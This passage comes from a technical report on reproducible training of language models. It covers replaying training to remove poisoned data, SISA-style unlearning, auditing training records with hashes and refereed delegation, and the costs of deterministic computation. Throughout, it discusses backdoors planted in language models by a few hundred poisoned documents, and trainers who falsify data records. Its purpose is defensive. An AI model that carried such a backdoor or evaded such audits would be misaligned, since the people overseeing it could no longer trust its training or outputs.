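Exact deletion barely changed these scores. X warns that the reference model's training differed in other ways, so comparing it with his models can't show the effect of deletion. The second row suggests another reason for caution, since the original model gave low probabilities even to answers it was supposed to keep. It had probably learned little of the material. A better test of poison removal, which X did not run, would start with a model that clearly had a backdoor, then check whether the replay removed it.

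Replay also removes only the data on the engineers' list. X's original design expands the list by searching for near-duplicates of each bad example, then for near-duplicates of those, until it finds no more. This can catch poison that an attacker has reworded, but the search could also reach harmless documents through a chain of similar ones. The released results don't show how well the search works.

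### How much of the run to replay

The earlier estimate that m randomly placed bad examples require replaying about m/(m + 1) of a single-pass run comes from the average position of the earliest one. Measure each position from 0, the start of the run, to 1, the end. A given example comes after point x with probability 1 − x, so all m do with probability (1 − x)ᵐ. The average position of the earliest is the area under this curve:

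∫₀¹ (1 − x)ᵐ dx = 1/(m + 1)

The expected share of the run to replay is everything after that point:

1 − 1/(m + 1) = m/(m + 1)

A set of m random points divides the run into m + 1 gaps with the same average length, and only the first gap is safe to keep.

| Bad examples | Expected share to replay | Chance that half the run or less is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 95.2% | About 1 in a million |
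| 250 | 99.6% | Practically none |

If 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for Souly's backdoor, were spread randomly through Open-1B's 80,957 training steps, the first would appear after about 320 steps on average. More frequent checkpoints would shorten the replay by at most 99 steps.

Training on the same data more than once increases the share of the run that must be replayed, because every bad example appears in the first pass. With E passes and m bad examples, the first bad example appears on average 1/(E(m + 1)) of the way through the run. Removing a single bad example therefore requires replaying on average 75% of a two-pass run, compared with 50% of a one-pass run.

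A bad batch is much easier to remove if it comes late in training, because there are fewer steps to replay. In the earlier example of a batch at step 80,050 of Open-1B, the engineers would replay 957 steps and keep 98.8% of the original training. A fault at step 52,341 would require replaying about 35% of the run. Removing a hundred bad examples from a batch takes no more replay than removing one, since the replay starts at the same checkpoint.

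Developers can influence these odds by choosing the order of their data. If they used a less trusted source only in the last 10% of training, even thousands of poisoned documents from it would require replaying at most 10% of the run. But this might make an attack more effective. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors slowly weakened during clean training, and poison at the end has little clean training after it.

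### Limiting the spread of bad data in advance

Another approach is to prevent any one example from influencing the whole model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated), which divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each one. The models' majority vote determines the output. Each example can influence only one model, so deleting it requires retraining only that model.

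They save more time by dividing each part into slices. The model first trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, then on slices 1 to 3, and so on, with a checkpoint before each new slice. If the bad example is in slice 40, the developer returns to the checkpoint after slice 39 and repeats the rest without the example. In the best case, with S parts and R slices in each, deleting one example is

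S × (R + 1)/2

times as fast as full retraining. That is 510 times for 20 parts of 50 slices. The best case requires the example to be in the last slice, however. If it is equally likely to be in any slice, the developer has to repeat about two thirds of that model's training on average, which makes the process about 30 times as fast as full retraining.

Bourtoule and colleagues found much smaller gains when they deleted several examples together, using 20 parts of 50 slices:

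| Data | Deleted examples | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Less than 2 percentage points |
| House numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Less than 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

Scattered examples are a problem here too. If m bad examples fall at random into S parts, the expected share of models to retrain is

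1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵐ

With 20 parts, deleting one example means retraining 5% of the models. Deleting 20 means retraining 64% on average, and deleting 60 means retraining 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues report that dividing the data stops saving time once the number of deletions reaches about three times the number of parts. For 250 examples, practically every model would need retraining.

The method may still be useful against poison, because it also divides the poisoned documents among the models. If 250 were split among 20 models, each model would see about 12 or 13. In tests by Souly and colleagues, the attack failed with 100 documents at every model size, so it might not create a backdoor in any of the 20. An attacker could respond by adding many more documents, and no one has tested this on language models trained with SISA. Bourtoule and colleagues deliberately left poisoning out of their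 study. They wanted to guarantee that nothing remained of a deleted example, which is a stricter standard than repairing the damage from an attack.

The accuracy loss is a bigger obstacle for language models. Each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data, and on ImageNet voting didn't make up for this. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by starting every model from one pretrained on other data, but any poison in that data would affect all 20 models. Answering a prompt would also require running every model.

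Majority voting suits tasks with a fixed set of answers. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) introduces new ways to combine the models for other tasks, such as adding their results to estimate a total. Recent work still focuses on classification. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses SISA to remove whole classes of images. SISA also doesn't repair an existing model, since the developer has to divide the data before training.

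Adapters are a more practical way to isolate data in fine-tuning. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model whose weights stay fixed. In X's original design, each group of fine-tuning data has its own adapter, and deleting a group means deleting its adapter. This removes the group's influence only if the developer hasn't merged the adapter into the main model and no other adapters trained while it was active. Adapters that did may have adjusted to it, as the last clean batch did in the toy example. Adapters can't isolate poison from pretraining, because that poison is already in the main model. X's released results don't include tests of this method either.

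### Repeating the later stages of training

Language models usually go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining. If the bad data was in pretraining, those later stages started from affected weights, so engineers have to repeat them after repairing the pretrained model.

Adding the old fine-tuning changes to the repaired model avoids repeating fine-tuning, but it can give the wrong result. Suppose step 3 in the toy example was fine-tuning, and it originally changed the model by −2.125. The repaired model is at 0.5 before that step, so adding the old change gives −1.625, the same wrong answer as subtracting the poisoned update. Repeating step 3 on the repaired model gives the correct value, 0.75.

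Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset is easy to repeat if the developer kept its data and settings. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the repaired model has to generate new answers, which the engineers must score with the same program. If people rated the original answers, their ratings don't apply to the new ones. X concludes that replay would have to cover the random choices and the environment used to produce the model's answers, as well as the ordinary training log.

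The work needed for a complete repair therefore depends on both the position of the bad data and the stage in which it appeared. For a model trained like Open-1B and then fine-tuned, the main cases would be:

| Location of the bad data | Pretraining to replay | Later stages to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents scattered through pretraining | 99.6% on average | All |
| One document at a random point in pretraining | 50% on average | All |
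| A source used only in the last 10% of pretraining | At most 10% | All |
| One batch at step 80,050 | 1.2% | All |
| Fine-tuning data only | None | Fine-tuning from the first bad batch, and everything after it |

Only the last three cases avoid retraining. With scattered poison, the replay is effectively a second pretraining run. Its advantage over an ordinary run is that engineers can check the result bit for bit and compare it with the original. If they only want a clean model, they may prefer to use the same computing time for a new run with better data and methods.

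An urgent case may need a temporary repair while the replay runs. X's original design includes one that adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the bad examples, then trains it briefly on clean data. The developer would use the repaired model only if it passed a set of tests, and would replace it when the exact replay finished. Approximate repairs like this can work well on one model and badly on another. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* that the success of several such methods depended heavily on the random seed used to train the original model. A developer should therefore test the repair on the damaged model, with the trigger if it's known, instead of relying on published success rates.

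## Checking from outside which data a model was trained on

Tracing and repair both rely on an accurate record of the training data. That record may be wrong if a developer, employee or contractor trained the model on data they didn't record. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an education start-up that pays a contractor to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on the start-up's data. The contractor could add documents that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor that promotes a political agenda, or save money by training for less time than agreed. The start-up receives only the finished weights and can't tell from them whether any of this happened.

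The contractor's own log can't prove which data a model was trained on, because whoever controls the log can alter it. An insider who adds 250 poisoned documents can leave them off the list of training examples, and a hash of that list shows only that the list hasn't changed since the hash was made. Publishing hashes during training makes the log harder to rewrite later, but doesn't correct entries that were false from the start.

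Proof that a model learned from the declared data doesn't rule out that it also learned from other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, considers a developer who trains a model first on a private collection and then on the trust's data.

Hatta compares this with a problem in ordinary software, where a compromised server can insert malicious code while turning clean source code into a program. Projects such as Debian try to make this step reproducible, so that anyone can repeat it and check that they get the same program bit for bit. Releasing every ingredient of a language model allows the same check only if the training is reproducible too.

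### How an outsider audits Open-1B

Gensyn published Open-1B's training data and code, along with its checkpoints and the hashes from every step. To audit step 52,341, an outsider would do the following:

1. Download the checkpoint from step 52,300 and check its hash.
2. Rebuild the next 41 batches from the published data and the training seed.
3. Replay the steps, doing the work of the 48 original GPUs in turn and adding up their gradients in the cluster's order.
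4. Compare the hash after each step with the published one.

This works on one machine with an NVIDIA or Apple GPU, or with only an ordinary processor.

If someone added an undeclared document at step 52,341, its gradient would change the weights, and a replay without it would give a different hash. But a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because a chip may have miscalculated in either run.

### What a match proves

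A match shows that the declared data and code turn one published state into the next. To verify the whole model, auditors must also check that the starting weights are the ones the published seed generates, that each stretch of training begins with the state that ended the one before, and that the last state is the released model. Unchecked starting weights could already contain the results of undeclared training.

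A match doesn't show that the declared data is harmless. A poisoned web page in Open-1B's public dataset would pass the audit, because the replay would include it too. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing doesn't remove a model's biases, though it shows auditors which data could have caused them. Investigators would still have to search that data for poison, but they would know it was complete.

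The audit covers only pretraining, so anyone who fine-tunes the model needs to publish a separate record. Auditors also rely on Gensyn's RepOps library, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. As in X's tests, a flaw in the shared code could go unnoticed because it would affect both runs.

### How many steps auditors need to replay

In Gensyn's tests, a machine with eight H100 GPUs trained on about 40,000 tokens per second, or 5,000 per GPU. At that speed, one H100 would take about two and a half years to replay all 400 billion tokens.

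Donaghy's team therefore proposes sharing the work among many auditors. If each took one interval between checkpoints, 810 auditors could cover the run. A typical interval would take about 26 hours on an H100, or 11 days on a computer a tenth as fast. The auditors would need to coordinate, because if each picked an interval at random, 810 audits would leave about 37% of the intervals unchecked, and covering every interval would take about 5,900 audits on average.

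Some auditors may also be careless or dishonest. Anyone can check a reported mismatch by repeating the step, but nobody has a reason to repeat a step falsely reported as a match. Suppose one auditor in ten can't be trusted, and three independent auditors check each interval. The chance that all three are unreliable is 1 in 1,000 for any one interval, but the chance that this happens at least once across 810 intervals is more than half.

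Checking only some of the steps can catch widespread tampering. If auditors choose a share q of the steps at random, after the developer has published all the hashes, and k steps are false, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| False steps | 1% of steps checked | 10% checked | 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

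A check of just 1% of training steps would probably catch an attacker who spreads 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps. It would usually miss an attacker who puts them all in one step, although Souly's experiments suggest that concentrating the poison makes it less effective.

One false step could also hide much more than a poisoned batch, because the weights could change in any way during a step that nobody replays. Auditors can look for unusually large changes between checkpoints, but a backdoor might not require one. Only replaying every step rules out a single false one. Donaghy and colleagues describe how outsiders could do this, but don't report any results from outside auditors.

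### Settling a disagreement

When a trainer and an auditor get different results, someone has to determine who is right without repeating the whole run. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), also from Gensyn, describes a way to do this called refereed delegation. A client gives the same job to two trainers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee, who can be the client, finds the first operation on which they differ and checks only that operation.

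Suppose the client in the toy example orders three training steps, all with target 1, but trainer B secretly uses the poisoned batch, with target 10, in step 2:

| Step | Trainer A's model | Trainer B's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 3.125 |

The referee repeats only step 2. Moving halfway from 0.5 to 1 gives 0.75, so trainer B is wrong. Repeating step 3 wouldn't help, because both trainers did it correctly from different starting points.

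For a real model, the referee first asks both trainers for the hashes of, say, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. Both trainers then replay the first interval that ends in different hashes and save 20 more checkpoints within it. For a run as long as Open-1B's, four rounds would narrow the dispute to one step, and each trainer would repeat less than 6% of the run. Saving 100 checkpoints per round would reduce this to about 1% but take more storage.

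The referee then looks inside the disputed step, which consists of a fixed sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. Both trainers supply hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation for which their records differ:

| What differs | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The operation or its connections | Compares them with the model the client specified |
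| An input | Traces it to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which both trainers agree |
| The output | Repeats that one operation |

If one trainer used undeclared data, the trainers' records would first differ where a training step loads its batch, and the referee could compare that batch with the client's copy.

The trainers can't change their account of the step halfway through. The hash each one gave at the beginning is the top of a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines the hashes of all the operations in pairs until one hash remains. Changing the record of any operation would change that hash.

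Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The client is guaranteed the correct result if at least one trainer is honest and the arithmetic is bit-for-bit reproducible. If every trainer is dishonest and they return different results, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's false result. If they all return the same false result, there is no dispute, so nobody checks it. The researchers therefore recommend choosing trainers who are unlikely to collude or to depend on the same data centre.

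Cryptographic proofs of correct training wouldn't require trusting the trainer, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

### Auditing on a different kind of GPU

Verde requires everyone to add numbers in the same order. Srivastava and colleagues get identical results on different NVIDIA GPUs without fixing the order. The trainer does each calculation in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the digits that the rounding removes.

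Occasionally, though, two nearly equal results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore keeps a log of which way some results were rounded, and the auditor copies those choices. This is easier to see with rounding to whole numbers:

| Trainer's result | Auditor's result | Ordinary rounding | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4999 | 2.5001 | 2 and 3 | Copy the trainer and round down to 2 |
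| 3.0001 | 2.9999 | 3 and 3 | Ignore the trainer's direction |

In the second row, the trainer rounded down to 3. An auditor who also rounded down would get 2, creating a difference where there was none. The log therefore records a rounding direction only for results close enough to a boundary.

The researchers trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The trainer and auditor got identical weights for every pairing of three GPU types. Their weights did not match when they used 64-bit arithmetic and rounding without the log. The auditor corrected only about 20 to 25 roundings per step on average.

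If the results differ, the auditor searches the trainer's hashes for the first disputed stretch of training, and a judge repeats only that stretch. A trainer who refuses to supply a hash fails the audit. Like Verde, the method needs at least one honest auditor.

A dishonest trainer could choose some of the rounding directions to influence the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this wouldn't let the trainer, who would still have to use the agreed data and settings, plant a backdoor of their choice, but leave a full analysis to future work. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that differences between GPUs stay within the extra digits. Srivastava's team also hasn't adapted the method to training spread over several GPUs.

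### Earlier checks that allow small differences

Before these exact methods, researchers proposed audits that accept an approximate replay. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes one intended to let the owner of a stolen model prove that they trained it, and to let developers check work done by untrusted machines. The trainer saves checkpoints and a list of the examples in each batch. A verifier replays some of the steps and accepts the record if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the saved ones, to allow for differences between chips and software. Replaying more steps gives more confidence but takes more computation.

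Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, extended this idea to the question of which data a developer used. Their proof-of-training-data also requires the developer to commit to a random seed, which prevents them from choosing starting weights or a data order that would support a false record. For stretches that the verifier replays, one of their tests measures the error as

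(distance between the replayed and saved checkpoints) / (average distance that the two moved from the previous checkpoint)

If both moved about 10 units and ended up 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The verifier has to decide how large an error to accept, and may reject an honest developer with noisy hardware if the limit is too strict or pass a dishonest one if it is too loose.

Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs no replay. Language models briefly become unusually good at predicting text they have just seen. A verifier can therefore measure how much the model improved between two neighbouring checkpoints, both on a sample of the text the developer declared it was trained on in that interval and on text it never read. Suppose the model improved by less than some amount on 10% of the unread texts. If the developer had skipped all the declared texts, about 10% of them should fall below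 the same mark. If only 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of them.

This can reveal that a developer left out declared data, but the verifier can't directly test for undeclared text without a copy of it. Srivastava and colleagues also point out that a model may not always memorize recent data in this way.

The larger problem for tracing poison is that these methods closely check only a small part of the run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the true one in only a few examples. They concentrate on larger changes, but a backdoor may need only 250 documents. The effect of one such document on an Open-1B batch could easily fall within a 2% allowance.

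### Whether an audit should tolerate any error

A tolerance can also lead an auditor to accept a false data record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed in experiments on standard image models that two different datasets could both account for the same checkpoints within a small error. The researchers concluded that such a record can't prove that a developer did not use a particular example. An auditor would instead need evidence that the developer followed the claimed procedure.

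Researchers disagree about how serious this is. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) attribute the strict position to Baluta and colleagues. On this view, computer arithmetic is deterministic, so an honest replay should match exactly and an auditor should reject any difference. Baluta's team also proved that the known methods of forging records can't achieve an exact match.

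Suliman and colleagues consider this too strict for most audits, because the original hardware and software may no longer be available. They measured how much honest replays differ on the same and different GPUs, using two image classifiers with about 62,000 and 5.75 million parameters. The errors in known kinds of false records were often several orders of magnitude larger than these differences. An auditor who bases the tolerance on measured hardware differences, instead of choosing a generous round number, could therefore detect these records.

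Exact matching is more practical for a model like Open-1B, because its arithmetic is designed to give the same bits on different chips. For an ordinarily trained model, an auditor without the original hardware and software usually has to accept some error. Suliman's results suggest that a tight tolerance can expose the false records known in 2024, but better methods of falsifying records could produce smaller errors. The results also come from models far smaller than any modern language model.

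Even an exact match doesn't prove mathematically that no other data could have produced the same update. Suliman and colleagues show that different batches can have identical gradients if their examples may contain any numbers. Finding such a batch made of valid examples, such as images with permitted pixel values, is much harder. The researchers suspect it may be computationally infeasible even for simple models but have not proved this.

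### Auditing a model without publishing it

Most leading developers don't publish their data or weights, so outsiders can't audit their models as they can audit Open-1B. Srivastava's method works for such a model only if the developer shares the weights with an auditor.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way to verify that large training runs comply with rules. During training, the developer saves the code, the batches and regular copies of the weights, and gives the verifier only their hashes. Later, the developer confirms that a computing cluster trusted by both sides can't communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage, then gives it the files. The cluster checks them against the hashes and replays parts of the run. The verifier learns whether the record passed, but doesn't see the data, weights or settings.

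The arrangement keeps the files secret but doesn't make the replay more exact. It uses a procedure similar to proof-of-learning, so unless the original training was reproducible on the trusted cluster, the verifier would still have to decide how much error to accept.

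## What reproducible training costs

In published tests, training that repeats bit for bit took anywhere from less than 1% longer than ordinary training to about 12 times as long. The slowdown depends mostly on whether the results have to match only on the same machines or also when the number or type of chips changes. Developers also have to keep checkpoints, old software and suitable machines for as long as they might want to replay the run.

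### Measured slowdowns

Rhyner and colleagues collected the overheads reported for several systems. They take the lowest figure in the table below, 2%, from *Scale Bitwise-Deterministic Pretraining with NVIDIA Megatron Core*, an October 2026 post on NVIDIA's technical blog. Megatron Core is NVIDIA's library for training large models. The figure for text generation comes from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang is a program for running language models.

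| Guarantee | Method | Test | Baseline | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | Megatron Core's deterministic mode | Training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats (model and GPUs not listed in the comparison) | Ordinary training | 2% |
| Run-to-run determinism | FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode | Attention backward pass, NVIDIA H800 | The same operation with atomic additions | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
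| Run-to-run determinism | DASH | Attention backward pass, NVIDIA H800 | FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode | Up to 1.28 times as fast |
| Same bits for any batch size | SGLang's deterministic mode | Text generation | Ordinary generation | 34.35% |
| Same bits for any batch size or tensor-parallel split | Tree-based kernels | 16-bit models, no backward pass | Ordinary execution | 22% to 63% |
| Layout and hardware invariance | CertiSum | Training steps of 8- to 14-billion-parameter models, one to four AMD MI350X | An inexact version of the same 4-bit program | 11.8% to 60.5% |
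| Hardware invariance | Open-1B | Training a 1.6-billion-parameter model in 8 bits, 8 to 48 NVIDIA H100 | PyTorch in 16 bits | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |

*DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of its deterministic, batch-invariant kernels as minimal but gives no overall figure, so it has no row here.

The rows measure different things, and FlashAttention-3's figure covers only the attention backward pass. A 37.9% drop in throughput makes that pass take 1/(1 − 0.379), or about 1.6, times as long. If the pass normally takes 10% of a training step, the whole step takes only about 6% longer. DASH's gain shrinks for the same reason. Qiang and colleagues found that it made complete transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model, 2% to 10% faster.

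The choice of baseline can even turn a slowdown into a speedup. On the same larger inputs, CertiSum took 0.81 to 1.00 times as long when compared with ordinary 16-bit training instead of inexact 4-bit training. Open-1B's comparison also mixes number formats. When Donaghy and colleagues ran their reproducible kernels in the same 16-bit format as PyTorch, a step took 12.2 times as long on one machine.

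CertiSum's overhead also varies with the workload. On smaller inputs it rose to between 15.4% and 77.3%, probably because each multiplication requires some fixed checking work. Switching from educational web pages to computer code made its steps take 16% to 22% longer, mostly because of extra checking and exact recomputation. Step times for the inexact 4-bit and 16-bit versions changed by less than 0.5%.

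EasyScale, a system in Rhyner's comparison that trains networks on a changing number of GPUs, adds less than 1% overhead when it guarantees reproducibility on one type of GPU. The overhead rises to 236% for image networks when results have to match across several types.

A developer who only needs a job to repeat itself on the same cluster will probably lose a few percent of training speed. The overhead of matching bits across different chips is much less certain. CertiSum adds far less overhead than Open-1B's method, but it has been timed on at most four GPUs, and nobody has used it for a complete training run.

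### Where Open-1B's time went

A main-phase step took about 28 seconds on the full cluster of six machines. The same step would take about 4.2 seconds at the speed Donaghy's team measured for PyTorch.

| Part of the step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Calculating gradients and updating weights | 19 seconds |
| Adding gradients across machines in a fixed order | 2.6 seconds |
| Hashing the training state | 6 seconds |

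The kernels take up most of the time. Open-1B's run used about 5% of the GPUs' theoretical computing capacity, compared with 27% for PyTorch on the same six machines. PyTorch loses more time to communication as the cluster grows, so its speed advantage falls from 6.8 times on one machine to 5.2 times on six. The cluster's network was slow, and a faster one might have kept that advantage larger.

The ordered method of adding gradients across machines slows down unevenly as the number of machines grows. In a separate test with 804 megabytes of gradients per GPU, it took 1.13 times as long as NCCL on two machines, 1.59 times on four and 3.54 times on six. It sends the whole set of gradients at each exchange, whereas NCCL sends only a fraction at a time. The pairs combine evenly when the number of machines is a power of two, such as two, four or eight. Six machines leave a group of four and a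 group of two, which need extra exchanges to combine their totals and send the result to every machine.

Hashing takes nearly the same time on any number of machines, so its share of each training step rises from 4.9% on one machine to 21.4% on six. Over the whole run, it took more than five of the 27.8 days of active training. Open-1B's steps took 5.2 times as long as PyTorch's without hashing and about 6.7 times as long with it.

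Hashing is needed only to check a replay against the original, not to make training reproducible. Donaghy and colleagues computed the hashes on CPUs, which meant copying the state out of GPU memory at every step. They plan to hash on the GPUs instead and expect this to remove nearly all of the added time. Hashing every tenth step would also cut the added time to about 0.6 seconds per step on average, but an auditor could then trace a mismatch only to a span of ten steps.

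The slowdown also affected the model's quality. Donaghy's team trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as OLMo 2 1B, citing the overhead and limited resources. At its measured speed, PyTorch could have processed about 2.7 trillion tokens on the same cluster in the same 27.8 days. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B after pretraining.

The 8-bit format may have cost some quality too. The team chose it because reproducible 16-bit training would have taken about 1.6 times as long. When they trained the same design in 16 bits with PyTorch, on the same data in the same order, the two training errors gradually moved about 0.2 apart. If the 8-bit model had the higher error, as one would expect, that is a substantial loss. Open-1B's error on held-out text fell roughly in proportion to T^(−0.05), where T is the number of training tokens. At that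 rate, lowering it from 2.58 to 2.38 would take

(2.58/2.38)²⁰ ≈ 5

times as much data. This is only a rough guide, because it extends the curve far beyond the end of the run.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Open-1B's checkpoints need little storage. Each takes about 16 gigabytes, and all 810 or so take about 13 terabytes. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, a single checkpoint alone would take 14 terabytes, at 14 bytes per parameter (2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it and 8 for the optimizer's two averages).

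Suppose such a model trains for 100,000 steps of 30 seconds each, or about 35 days:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Total storage | Longest replay to reach any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 140 petabytes | 4.5 minutes |
| 100 | 1,000 | 14 petabytes | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.4 petabytes | 8.3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 | 140 terabytes | 3.5 days |

The replay times assume that engineers can use the original cluster at its original speed.

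Saving every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 takes another 12.6 petabytes and shortens a replay by at most 7.5 hours. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month and the cluster has 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, the extra checkpoints cost $252,000 a month and 7.5 hours of cluster time costs $150,000. To justify the extra checkpoints, the developer would need to run about two searches a month that each save the full 7.5 hours.

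Since exact replay can recreate missing checkpoints, developers might save only every 1,000 steps and replay one interval in detail after a fault appears.

### Old software and spare machines

Zhou and colleagues note that large training runs last for weeks on software that changes rapidly. To reproduce a run, engineers have to preserve the old software versions and many settings that ordinary users never touch. For example, vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeating experiments with the reinforcement-learning system vime, requires users to uninstall FlashAttention-3 and choose a different attention implementation. They must also fix the method NCCL uses to add numbers, forbid nondeterministic algorithms in another NVIDIA library, and set the working memory of a third.

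Developers can upgrade the software during a run if they do so at a checkpoint, record the step, and keep a copy of both versions. A replay that crosses that step then has to switch versions at the same point. Replaying a run years later is harder because the old driver may not support new GPUs and may have security flaws that its maker no longer fixes. Engineers might need to keep a few old machines, disconnected from the internet, to run it.

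A run with only run-to-run determinism must be replayed on the original arrangement of GPUs, and a developer's largest cluster is usually busy training the next model. In the example above, replaying 99 steps would occupy 10,000 GPUs for 50 minutes, or about 8,250 GPU-hours. With layout invariance, engineers could use 1,000 GPUs instead, if the model fits on them, but the replay would take more than eight hours. Paying for a stricter guarantee during training can therefore save money later, but only if someone needs a replay.

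### Reinforcement learning

Reproducible reinforcement learning also requires deterministic text generation, which is slower. LMSYS reports an overhead of 34.35% for SGLang, compared with 61.5% for the earlier Thinking Machines Lab kernels it builds on. If generation normally accounts for 70% of a run's time and takes 34% longer, the whole run takes about 24% longer, not counting any slowdown in the training itself.

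LMSYS tested this by training Qwen3-8B twice and getting identical curves. That is encouraging, but identical curves are weaker evidence than identical weights.

Asynchronous training, in which some machines generate answers while others update the model, is harder to reproduce. Even if every calculation is deterministic, small timing differences can change which answers enter a batch and which version of the model generated them.

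The simplest solution is to make every machine wait for the slowest one, which can waste a lot of time. Suppose eight groups of GPUs each write answers for one batch. Seven finish in two minutes, but the eighth takes six because one of its answers is very long. The first seven then sit idle for four minutes each, which wastes 28 of the 48 available group-minutes, or 58%.

Recording the answers and their arrival order avoids the waiting and is enough to replay the original updates. But in a counterfactual replay the model writes new answers, and no record exists of when those would have arrived. The developer needs a fixed rule instead, such as always training on answers written by the model from two updates earlier. Machines would then wait only when an answer took longer than two updates.

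### Data that has to be deleted

Replaying a training step exactly requires the original text, but a developer may have to delete some of that text because of a privacy request or an expired licence. Replaying the step with a placeholder for the deleted text would produce different weights, so an auditor would see a mismatch even if the developer had reported the original run honestly.

Auditors can still check most of a training run after some of its data is deleted. Suppose a developer has to delete a document that Open-1B used at step 52,341. Auditors could replay training from the checkpoint at step 52,300 through step 52,340, and from the checkpoint at step 52,400 onward. If the developer saved the training state from right after step 52,341 before deleting the document, auditors could also replay the steps from there to 52,400, and would have to take only step 52,341 on trust.

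For Open-1B, each extra checkpoint would take 16 gigabytes. For the trillion-parameter model, 1,000 deletions that affected 1,000 different steps would take another 14 petabytes. Keeping those checkpoints may also defeat the purpose of the deletion, since the model had already learned from the text when the developer saved them. A developer who also had to remove the text's influence would need to replace every later checkpoint with one from a counterfactual replay. Nobody could then audit the original run from that point on.

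### Cheaper choices

Fixing the random seeds and recording the data order is the useful measure with the least overhead. AMD says seeded training adds little overhead, unlike its bitwise-deterministic mode, and the data-order log is tiny compared with the checkpoints. Software for this is also improving. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that prepares data during training and keeps each batch identical when the number of GPUs changes, as long as the data recipe stays the same.

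With only a data log, engineers can still look up a batch and rerun training without it, but they have to allow for chance differences between runs. Suppose these have a standard deviation of s, and removing the batch changes the result by d. If the engineers do n runs with the batch and n without, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For the effect to be at least twice that error, they need

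n ≥ 8s²/d²

If s is 3 percentage points, engineers need one run of each kind when the batch raised the rate of bad answers by 9 points, and 18 of each when it raised the rate by 2 points. Exact replay doesn't eliminate all this work, because engineers still need random removals as controls.

At Open-1B's speed, including hashing, one reproducible run takes as much computing time as nearly seven ordinary ones. A developer who wanted only to test suspected data might learn more by using that time for ordinary runs. But an outsider couldn't use those runs to verify the released weights, which was the purpose of Open-1B.

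Another choice is to train normally and use deterministic kernels only for short investigations. Engineers start from a saved checkpoint and run the next 100 steps twice, once with the suspected batch and once without it. Neither rerun exactly matches the original run, but the two reruns differ only in whether they include that batch. Lee's team got its accurate influence scores on short runs like these.

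With this approach, the developer accepts the slowdown from determinism only when something goes wrong. A 2% slowdown throughout a 100,000-step run adds the time of 2,000 ordinary steps, even if no fault ever appears. When a batch is tested with 21 replays of 100 steps each, a 20% slowdown adds the time of 420. However, a fragile fault may not reappear on the new branch. Engineers also can't use the branch to check whether a chip miscalculated in the original run, because the bits would differ even if the chip had worked correctly.

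Limiting determinism to fine-tuning is often a good compromise. If fine-tuning takes 1% of the total computing time, doubling its length adds only 1% to the total. This choice suits a company that adapts someone else's model using data from outside suppliers. It can't help trace poison from pretraining, and if the fine-tuning includes reinforcement learning, the company still has to solve the problems of timing and generation.

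### What developers do in practice

The most direct public evidence of determinism at scale comes from ByteDance. Qiang's team, which includes ByteDance engineers, writes that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry and that DASH's average gain of about 5% matches the company's internal experience on thousands of GPUs. ByteDance also compares runs bit for bit to debug production training. DeepSeek built deterministic kernels for its trillion-parameter model, and Google described PaLM as bitwise reproducible in 2022.

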